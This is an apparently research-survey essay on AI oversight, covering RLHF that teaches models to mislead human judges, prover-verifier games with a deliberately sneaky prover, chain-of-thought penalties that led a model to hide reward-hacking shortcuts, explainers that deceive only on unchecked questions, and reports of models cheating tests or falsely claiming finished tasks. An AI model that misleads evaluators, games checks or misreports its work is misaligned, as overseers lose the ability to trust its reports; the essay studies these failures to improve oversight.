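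Participants wrote down their thinking along with their moves, and according to the preprint, the researchers marked a right move wrong if the reasoning behind it was wrong. That makes lucky guesses and blind copying less likely to explain the scores. In general comments, the grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

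The most detailed comment in the paper is about a quiet queen move. The grandmaster explained that it stops an enemy knight from advancing, protects a pawn and puts the queen on a better square in case White later pushes a pawn in front of its own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". The comment explains why the move works rather than just admiring it. But it covers only one position, and the grandmaster had AlphaZero's analysis to hand. It doesn't identify what this position has in common with the bishop puzzle, which belongs to the same concept.

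The researchers can't say exactly what the two have in common either. They describe the concept as using tactical threats to serve long-term plans and improve the placement of pieces, but warn that this may not capture it. Their graph of its connections to named human concepts links it to gaining space and recapturing pieces. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward. The lack of an exact description makes it hard for anyone to say where the concept should stop applying, but, as with the jagged curves in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, it doesn't prove that the grandmaster missed the concept.

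Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions would need a larger one. It is reasonable evidence that the best human players can learn something from AlphaZero's internal knowledge by studying selected examples. It is still unclear whether they learned the selected concepts, a more general style or a habit of calculating further. There was no later test of whether the improvement lasted.

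### Why chess is a favourable case

In chess, players can test a strange idea by playing it. If moves that look wrong keep winning games against strong opponents, they are good moves, whatever anyone thinks of the reasons for them. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because of this, and note that the value of a new concept is harder to confirm at the frontier of science or medicine. Centuries of recorded games also gave them a reasonable estimate of what people already know.

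The choice of students also made the teaching easier. The researchers chose world-class players because they expected that only people at the limit of human knowledge could take the next step beyond it, and these players could learn from examples alone, without new words. An overseer who had to learn a model's knowledge of protein folding might have neither advantage. Even after being taught, the grandmasters disagreed with AlphaZero on 28 of the 52 new puzzles, so they would still have been unreliable judges of its moves. Those puzzles covered only 13 concepts, which had been strictly selected for being easy to teach.

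Chess also let the grandmasters learn ideas they would have considered implausible. In Christiano's scheme, advice loses points when people find it hard to believe, which protects them from rules like the one about white ground. But true ideas that seem unnatural to people lose points too, and what only a machine knows may often seem unnatural. Enough known cases can outweigh the penalty, and AlphaZero can produce as many games as anyone needs. In a field where results arrive slowly or not at all, people's sense of what is plausible would matter much more, and they could reject what the machine had to teach them.

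## What happens when explanations are trained to score well?

In most experiments so far, nobody had trained the explanations to score well on the test. A developer with a good test may want to reward a model for explanations that score well. The scores would probably rise, but the test might stop measuring understanding.

A careful reader is more likely to accept a sound argument than an unsound one, so her approval is some evidence that an argument is sound. When approval is the reward in reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at an explanation, and training makes the attempts that earned more approval more likely. An explanation can earn approval by being sound or by hiding the step where it fails. If hiding the step is easier to learn, training will make it more common, and approval will become weaker evidence of soundness. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says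 that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make traits like hiding a faulty step more common.

The table gives the cheapest way to raise each of three rewards.

| Reward | What the developer wants | Cheapest way to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Sound arguments for right answers | Make wrong answers look right |
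| A simulator's accuracy | An accurate account of how the model decides | Answer the expected what-if question in advance, or behave more predictably |
| A student's later score on held-out items | Knowledge the student can apply | Drill the student on items like those in the test, or pass on information that only a machine can use |

### Training for approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. People compare or rate answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes the answers harder for people to judge.

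In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general comparisons of chatbots. In the second task, a model wrote short programs. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with about two simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

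Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 programming students then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the programmers had ten.

| | Passages, specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
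| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. If accuracy had not changed, the first two rows would imply that nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers, and that with the specific reward people accepted fewer right ones. People became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which signal detection theory calls a loss of sensitivity, as well as more willing to accept answers.

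The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The passage task had only one wrong option, so both versions argued for the same wrong answer, and harder questions can't explain the difference. This makes it more plausible that preference training contributed to the lower verifiability that Zhu and colleagues found in stronger models.

Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, it invented economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. The programs it wrote after training were harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set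 of tests. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models were small and are now old, and people with more time might have caught more errors. But a developer who checks a model by reading a few samples could be misled in the same way. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them (AUC 0.993), but little better than chance on programs from the models in the study.

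### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers removes the pressure to persuade but does nothing to keep its working clear. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

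The researchers' alternative was a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

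In the version that worked best, the reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for other attempts at the same problem:

| Solution | Reward |
|---|---|
| More convincing than average, and fits the role | V′ |
| More convincing than average, but doesn't fit the role | −V′ |
| No more convincing than average | −1 |

The game is meant to produce two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, for provers with no limits on what they can compute, the game has a suitable equilibrium exactly when both properties hold. Real models can only approximate these properties.

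Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find errors that the verifier missed. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as the model's original ones and were correct much more often. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest that the gap might shrink if one model reasoned without having to be legible and another turned the result into a clear justification.

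The game also produced a model that is good at misleading people. In a pilot study that the researchers say may have been flawed, people found the sneaky prover's errors harder to spot in later rounds.

When the prover was rewarded only for the verifier's score, without the separate roles, it learned to write convincing solutions that were mostly wrong, and its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on these solutions generally made it harder to fool, but people's judgements did not clearly improve in another possibly flawed pilot.

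The verifier's size also mattered. The game worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training computation. Training was unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool and the solutions were hard to read, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. The researchers did not tune every setting, so these limits are uncertain. The method also requires the correct answer to every training problem.

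### Training for prediction

Developers can score a simulator's predictions without an answer key, and the score doesn't depend on whether the simulator finds the explanation convincing. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses this score as a reward to train models' chains of thought.

Their main experiments add a hint to a two-option question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. Training then has four steps, which they repeat for up to six rounds:

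1. The model answers the question with the hint and without it.
2. A simulator reads the version with the hint, the model's reasoning and its answer, and predicts its answer without the hint.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence openly. It gets up to ten attempts to make the simulator predict correctly.
4. Training makes reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely, and reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely.

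In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and the prompt adds that the user thinks it was not. The model gpt-oss-120b answered that it was not wrong, but it gave the opposite answer when the prompt left out the opinion. Before training, its reasoning did not mention the opinion. After training, the model reasoned that eating the donut was wrong and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." Training did not change the answer, but a reader could now predict from the reasoning what the model would have answered without the opinion.

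Hase and Potts scored how well the simulator could tell when a hint had changed an answer:

G-mean = √(share of changed answers identified × share of unchanged answers identified)

If the model blamed the hint every time and a simulator believed it, the simulator would identify none of the unchanged answers and score zero. The model therefore has to learn when to mention the hint. Karvonen and colleagues had instead trained models to imitate investigators' reports, and the resulting explanations made strong simulators less accurate.

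Training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions, and the paper's summary gives a typical gain of 35. On questions about logical entailment, the simulator identified 87% of the answers that a hint had changed, up from 12%, while wrongly attributing an answer to the hint less than 3% of the time. The improvement extended to hints kept out of training, but hardly to hints against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. For hints against an answer, the G-mean of another model, Qwen3-235B, rose only from 53% to 57%.

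The gains were much smaller when a language model wrote more varied changes to the question, such as replacing "most" with "least". Simulators became about 2 points more accurate, and they didn't improve on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

Some of that small gain came from changes in the model's answers. On everyday moral questions and legal questions, a simulator that saw the answer but not the reasoning also improved, so the model had become more predictable without its reasoning becoming more informative. The reasoning itself helped more than before only on the entailment questions and a set of questions about justice, where its contribution rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0 respectively.

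The planted hints are probably easier because the only what-if question is what the model would have answered without the hint. The reasoning can state that answer, as it did for the donut. With varied changes, the reasoning has to help with questions the model hasn't seen. Hase and Potts found no transfer between the two kinds of training. The training also lowered the model's accuracy on the questions themselves by about one or two points, though they expect that adding a reward for correct answers would recover this.

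### Penalising what the reasoning reveals

Hase and Potts did not penalise the model for following a hint, and Google's experience suggests that this was wise. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

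To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

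If the 26% rise applies to shortcuts as a whole, every 100 shortcuts at the start would become 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention would rise from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would fall only from about 89 to 80. The model would still have mentioned most of its shortcuts, but with far fewer telltale words. Someone who tracked only those words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking, even though it was growing.

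Rewarding a model for the simulator's accuracy should discourage it from hiding shortcuts, because hidden shortcuts make it harder to predict. But if a developer also penalises the shortcuts that the model's reasoning reveals, the two incentives will conflict, and the model may learn to hide the ones that the simulator's questions are unlikely to cover.

### Training for what a student learns

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) uses a forward simulation test. A student studies examples of a teacher model's decisions, with or without explanations, and then predicts the model's decisions on held-out items. No explanations are available during the predictions, so the student can't be swayed by one at that point. The score is the simulatability gain, here the difference in accuracy between students who studied with explanations and students who studied without them.

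In the main experiments, the teacher classified film reviews as positive or negative, the explanations highlighted 10% of the words, and the students were other neural networks.

To test whether the measure could be gamed, the researchers highlighted the first tenth of each positive review and the second tenth of each negative one. Anyone who saw such a highlight during a test could tell the teacher's verdict from its position. But one network trained on 1,000 reviews with these highlights later agreed with the teacher on only 82.8% of new reviews, compared with 91.5% without highlights and 93.9% with the best genuine method.

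The trick did seem to help another network, raising its accuracy from 71.1% to 77.4% after it was trained on 4,000 reviews. But random highlights raised it to 75.8%, so most of the gain came from the extra task of predicting highlights rather than from any information in them. Comparing against meaningless explanations is therefore as useful here as it was in the heatmap study by Colin and colleagues.

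Pruthi and colleagues also point out that an explanation could consist of all the teacher's weights, which a machine student could copy to get a perfect score. They close this loophole by allowing only formats that people can understand and by using students built differently from the teacher.

*Learning to Scaffold* (2022) turned the measure into a training goal. Its method adjusts explanations so that students who learn from them become better at predicting the teacher. These students predicted the teacher significantly better than students who learned from earlier kinds of explanation. The new explanations also looked more like the ones people would give, but that does not show that people would learn more from them.

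Pruthi and colleagues tested 30 people on the original measure. Each person saw 40 reviews with highlights, then predicted the teacher's verdict on 20 new reviews without highlights. Average accuracy was 69.0% for people shown the highlights that worked best for machines, 68.0% for those shown LIME's highlights and 75.0% for those shown randomly highlighted words. With only about ten people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that the highlights that helped machines also helped people.

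### What resistance to gaming costs

A human student's unassisted score on varied new items is probably the hardest of these rewards to game, because a persuasive explanation won't raise the score unless the student learns something from it. It is also the most expensive, since reinforcement learning may need many thousands of scores, each requiring a person's time and perhaps a week's delay. Machine students are much cheaper, but they may learn from explanations that don't help people. Test items also have to differ enough from the lesson that drilling won't raise scores. Scoring agreement with the teacher rewards passing on the teacher's mistakes, while scoring correctness requires an answer key.

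Rewarding a simulator's accuracy is a less demanding option for a developer who wants to know how a model decides. Its main drawbacks are a small loss of accuracy and the need to test many kinds of change, since the training has generalised poorly from one kind to another. It also doesn't reward the model for being right. Prover-verifier games do, and they train the verifier against deliberate deception, but they lose more accuracy and need known answers. Approval is simple to collect and works on any question, but it is the easiest reward to raise without improving the explanation.

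After training on any of these rewards, a developer needs a measure that played no part in the training. If she rewards a simulator's accuracy, for example, she could give people an unassisted test. This test will also lose its value if she keeps adjusting the training until the results improve, because she will be selecting explanations for their scores on it too.

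## Can success on checkable questions certify a judge on uncheckable ones?

The scores in these experiments depend on answers that the experimenters had or could get, but an overseer may need to rely on a judge where nobody has the answer. The natural argument for trusting the judge there is that she made few errors where experimenters could check her, so she will make few elsewhere.

That argument depends on an assumption about the uncheckable questions that a good score on checkable ones cannot confirm. Some experiments can make the assumption more believable, and others give reasons to doubt it.

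### From one set of questions to another

Suppose experimenters measure a judge's error rate on checkable questions, which come from a distribution C. An overseer then relies on her for questions from another distribution, U. If she judges any given question equally well in both settings, then:

error on U ≤ error on C + d(C, U)

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that C and U give to any set of questions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no questions in common. If d is 0.3, the distributions overlap by 70%. In the worst case, the judge gets everything in the other 30% of U wrong, and all her errors on C fall within the overlap. If her measured error on C is 5%, her error on U could therefore be as high as 35%.

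A longer test barely helps. If the judge makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen questions, her error rate on questions of that kind is probably below 1%, since a judge with a 1% error rate would answer all 300 correctly only about 5% of the time. Her error rate on U could still be as high as 31%. A perfect score on 3,000 questions would lower that limit only to 30.1%.

The 1% figure also combines two kinds of error: accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. If only 30 of the 300 answers she judged were wrong, her perfect score shows only that she accepts fewer than about 10% of wrong answers.

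The real problem is worse than this example, because no question is both checkable and uncheckable. C and U therefore share no questions, so d is 1 and the inequality allows any error rate. To get a smaller distance, researchers have to describe questions by features, such as subject or argument length, and treat questions with the same features as equivalent. They must then assume that the judge errs equally often on checkable and uncheckable questions with the same features.

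Under that assumption, they can also reweight the measured error rates to match the mix of questions the overseer faces. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Argument the judge must assess | Share of checkable questions | Share of uncheckable questions | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 20% | 2% |
| Long | 50% | 50% | 8% |
| Relies on concepts new to people | 0% | 30% | No data |

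The judge's error on the checkable questions is 5%, and the distance between the two mixtures is 0.3. Short and long arguments contribute 4.4 percentage points to her error on the uncheckable questions (0.2 × 2% + 0.5 × 8%). The third kind could add 0 to 30 points, so her total error could be anywhere from 4.4% to 34.4%. Reweighting can correct for kinds of question that are rare in the test, but it can't correct for the third kind because the test has none. Similarly, false advice about huskies on grass could survive imitative generalisation because no labelled photograph showed a husky on grass.

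### Reasons to extrapolate

Judges use many of the same skills on both kinds of question. Someone who can spot a contradiction or a missing control group in a study can also do so when nobody has confirmed the study's conclusion. Many uncheckable questions also have checkable parts, such as a calculation or a quotation.

A judge's error rate may also rise smoothly with difficulty. If so, researchers could fit a curve to the levels they can score and extend it to the levels they can't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes how Engels and colleagues looked for such trends in four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Oversight became less successful in all four as the stronger system improved. If the decline is regular enough, a developer could estimate in advance when oversight will become too unreliable.

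More evidence comes from training language models on easy problems and testing them on hard ones. Researchers hope a model will learn something general from problems people can grade and apply it to problems they can't. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) cites several successes. In one, detectors that use a model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones were trained on simple statements and also worked on harder multiple-choice questions. But the paper argues that standard benchmarks don't represent the difficulties of supervising tasks beyond human ability, and it tests such methods on data meant to be more realistic.

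A model's success on harder problems can depend as much on what it learned from as on how hard the problems are. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and on an arithmetic card game, then tested them on harder versions with larger grids, more boxes, bigger numbers or an extra card. Models that had learned only from answers seemed to rely on shortcuts that failed on these versions, while models that had learned from worked reasoning did consistently better. By analogy, a judge who has practised checking the steps of an argument may be better prepared for uncheckable questions than one who has learned which answers tend to be right.

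Other results are less encouraging. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted problems by difficulty and found that training on easier ones did not consistently help with harder ones, or vice versa. A high score on hard questions therefore doesn't guarantee competence on easier ones.

These experiments concern how models learn, so they are only indirect evidence about how well a person judges. Because the hard problems needed known answers to be scored, the experiments can show that a skill carries over from easy to hard questions, but not from checkable to uncheckable ones.

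### Reasons to doubt it

Checkability probably makes a difference, because what makes a question checkable often also helps the judge. A question may be checkable because a short calculation settles it, or because people have seen how many similar cases turned out. A judge who has learned the outcomes of a thousand earlier verdicts also knows which of her hunches to trust, but she has no such experience with questions that never get an answer.

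Checkable and uncheckable questions may also differ in subject matter. A researcher can check whether a program runs by executing it, but must use judgement to decide what an experiment on today's models implies about future ones. Skill at the first task may be weak evidence of skill at the second.

People also make the same mistakes as one another. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. When one side used jargon, extra length, fallacies or an early framing of the case, verdicts shifted towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The researchers selected debates in which these techniques swayed at least one language model, so ordinary debates might show a smaller effect.

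In a detective story with a known culprit, experimenters can measure such a bias and correct for it. On an uncheckable question, they would see only that the judge found one side more convincing. Asking more judges would not help if they all had the same bias.

Agreement among experts can be misleading for the same reason. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, which most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. A panel of them would have agreed that it existed. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's special relativity eventually changed physicists' minds, but an overseer may have to decide before any such correction arrives.

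An explainer that can recognise which questions experimenters will check could explain those honestly and give misleading explanations for the rest. The judge would then err more often on uncheckable questions, even if they matched the test questions in subject, length and difficulty. No reweighting of the test results would reveal this, because the extra errors would come from the explainer's behaviour.

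People may not notice the clues. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research assistant that saves a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", which the model under test could read. They add that models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle features that a human reviewer would not think to check. Training that rewards convincing explanations could have a similar effect, even if the explainer does not intend to deceive anyone, when reviewers catch errors on checkable questions but miss them on others.

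### When nobody can grade the true task

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, apply these concerns to a plan that several AI researchers have proposed. Under this plan, AI agents would do a growing share of the research needed to make the next generation of AI systems safe, and people would review the results. The work would produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next system is to secretly pursue goals of its own.

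Much of that work is what the researchers call hard to supervise and fuzzy. It has no clear criteria for success, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Since people can't reliably grade the task they care about, which the researchers call the true task, they might train an agent on a similar but easier one, called the training proxy. In the researchers' example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

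An agent might become excellent at the proxy by learning how models behave in those tests. If the tests fail to measure honesty, that skill won't help it design better tests. To find out whether the proxy training worked, someone would have to grade the agent's experiment designs, which nobody could grade reliably in the first place. The same argument applies to a judge's score on checkable questions.

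Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research done by AI agents to be harder to find than those in human research. Besides the effects of training for approval, some of the agents' arguments may use concepts that people don't have, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

Even a judge who assesses every study correctly can go wrong when combining them. Suppose ten studies all indicate that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as 10% if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption. The judge's success on individual studies wouldn't show that she can tell whether their errors are independent.

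The argument shows that developers need either a theory that reliably predicts how skills carry over or a better way to grade the true task. It doesn't show that extrapolation will fail, since a training proxy or a judge might still work well.

### Judges who know less than the experimenters

Researchers can imitate part of the overseer's position by using judges who don't know the answers, though the experimenters do. Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment of this kind, called sandwiching, in 2021. The model sits between non-experts, who know less than it does about a subject, and experts, who can evaluate its work. The non-experts try to supervise the model without the experts' help, and researchers then use the experts' answers to check how well the non-experts did. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a supervision method as successful to the extent that non-experts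 using it match the results experts would get.

Bowman and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in 2022. People who could converse with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either could alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that part of the gain may have come from a simple strategy, in which participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. On questions of factual knowledge, people did worse when the conversation went beyond one exchange. Harder questions could also have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless. But the simple strategy would stop working once the model knew everything the judge knew.

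Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the model they would talk to was usually but not always right. They answered 55% correctly on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model's answers were right 75% of the time, so the participants would have done better by accepting all of them.

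Each participant saw exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly, so there were 192 chances to catch an error. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of these cases (38%), compared with about 82% of the cases where the model had been right. In 20 of the 72, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its responses. By this count, questioning the model exposed about a fifth of its errors (40 of 192).

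Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not detectably higher. In a second experiment, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

When the model is usually right, a judge can score well on a test by deferring to it. In consultancy, experimenters prevent this by assigning the explainer an answer to argue for that is wrong half the time, so a judge who always accepts it scores 50%. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate. This suggests that results with today's explainers may not extrapolate to more capable ones.

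In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and researchers often use consultancy as a baseline for it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose judges so that about half began with a correct general belief about the topic. In one experiment, people read a debate on one question and then answered another question about the same topic. For example, someone might read about US policy towards supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000.

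| What judges read and answered | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, same question | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, same question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The rise in the second row is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but scores started below the 50% expected from guessing. Judges who replaced their first answers with random guesses would have gained almost nine of the 16 points on average. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, in which guessing could easily produce the final score of 57.6%. The debate may mainly have weakened people's mistaken beliefs.

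The third row is most relevant to extrapolation because it tests whether a debate helps with a question it didn't cover. Carro and colleagues say the benefit transferred, but the difference is about seven people and is not statistically significant (p = 1.0). Even a clear result would have shown transfer only to another checkable question on the same topic.

Debate did not consistently help language models as judges. In one version of the experiment, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% with debate, though that drop could be due to chance.

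Elasky and colleagues may have identified when debate helps such judges. They used programming problems and logic puzzles that a computer can mark. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, and in the debate condition another model could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Debate improved the judging in three of the five pairings they tested, where it lowered by 7 to 10 percentage points the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

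In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The researchers suggest that developers measure both conditions before relying on debate. But developers can't measure the critic's advantage without knowing which solutions are right, so on uncheckable questions they would have to extrapolate that advantage from checkable ones too. Elasky and colleagues say it is an untested hypothesis that their result extends to such questions.

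### Designs that narrow the gap

Sandwiching and consultancy test whether a judge can manage without knowledge that others have. Other designs relax different assumptions.

| Design | Assumption it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed answers | The score doesn't depend on the judge or explainer having seen the answers | Questions that nobody can answer |
| Questions resolved later | The judge does as well when nobody yet knows the answer | Questions that never resolve, or resolve too late |
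| Planted errors | The judge can find faults in the uncheckable material itself | Errors unlike the planted ones |
| Hostile explainers | The score doesn't depend on the explainer's honesty | Explainers more capable than the ones in the test |
| Difficulty ladder with the top levels withheld | Error follows a predictable curve as questions get harder | Whether uncheckable questions follow the same curve |

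Sealed answers stay hidden from all participants until the judge has given her verdict. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how researchers can collect them. The team asked physicists for 50 research problems with unpublished answers and requested that they not publish the answers soon. However, some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so the team could not rule out that answers had leaked. The study tested whether AI agents could solve the problems, but judges could also assess the agents' solutions before seeing the answers.

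Questions that resolve later are uncheckable when the judge answers them. An overseer could have judges assess a model's predictions about experiments that nobody has run yet, then run the experiments and score the verdicts. This tests whether judges do worse when no one has the answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a quicker substitute, using research finished after the model's training data ends. Other people already know those results, so judges must not have heard of them. Both versions still favour questions that someone can eventually settle, and a prediction about next month's experiment may be easier to judge than one about a system that doesn't exist yet.

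Experimenters can use planted errors even where nobody can say whether a whole piece of research is right. Suppose they hide 40 errors in a set of AI-written papers, and a judge finds 30 of them, along with 15 errors that nobody planted. If the natural errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, there were about 20 and she missed about five. But if she finds only a quarter of the natural errors, there were 60 and she missed 45. The second case is more likely if the papers come from a model whose training has already removed the errors that people notice.

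Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an AI agent to hide errors while another team, also using AI, looks for them. This combines planted errors with a hostile explainer, and would probably produce subtler errors than people would think to plant. Using a hostile explainer also helps when explainers can recognise which questions are checked, because one told to deceive the judge has no reason to save its deception for unchecked questions, unless it deliberately deceives badly to make the judge look reliable.

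Researchers using a difficulty ladder forecast the judge's error rate on the hardest levels before scoring them. If she errs on 2%, 4% and 8% of questions at the first three levels, they might expect 16% and 32% at the next two. Results close to those figures would make the trend more credible, while a jump to 60% would show that it does not hold. There are reasons to expect jumps. Bowkis and colleagues report that when developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples.

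*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows that experts can also pool partial knowledge about questions none of them could answer alone. A heart specialist, for example, may be able to rule out a heart condition without knowing what illness the patient has. Suppose each question has five options and an expert rules out one of the four wrong ones at random. A judge's wrong choice then has a one-in-four chance of being the option ruled out, so if the experts contradict 5% of her choices, her error rate is about 20%. This method doesn't need a full answer key, but it does need a list of possible answers and experts who are right about what they exclude.

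### Checks that need no extrapolation

Sometimes a judge doesn't have to rely on her record at all. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes reviews in which she accepts a claim only after it passes checks with a known chance of missing an error.

Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two very large tables of numbers correctly. The judge can test the result with Freivalds' check, which multiplies the tables by a random list of zeros and ones. A wrong result passes at most half the time, however the model defends it, and has less than a one in 1,000 chance of passing ten independent checks. These limits follow from the mathematics of the check, so they don't depend on this claim resembling earlier ones.

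Zhang and colleagues also allow for mistakes by the reviewer. More checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but they tire the reviewer and give a true claim more chances to fail by accident. Several small checks can be safer than one large one if each is easy enough to carry out reliably. The researchers proved these results mathematically but did not test them on people.

The method works only if a claim has parts that someone can test. A conference schedule has a finite list of requirements about speakers and rooms, and checking one at random has a known chance of exposing a conflict. No such list exists for the claim that a training method will keep a future model honest.

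### The boundary moves

Questions can become checkable when tools improve. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the AI system Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. According to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it would fill about 60,000 pages as ordinary text.

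A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, and specialists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis that it contains. The communities confirmed four things:

- The statement in Mathlib says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- Alpöge's code compiles without errors.
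- The theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several independent proof checkers accept the proof.

Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that, given the standard axioms of set theory, they cannot accept a false proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein reports that further checks of all 175,187 files also found no errors.

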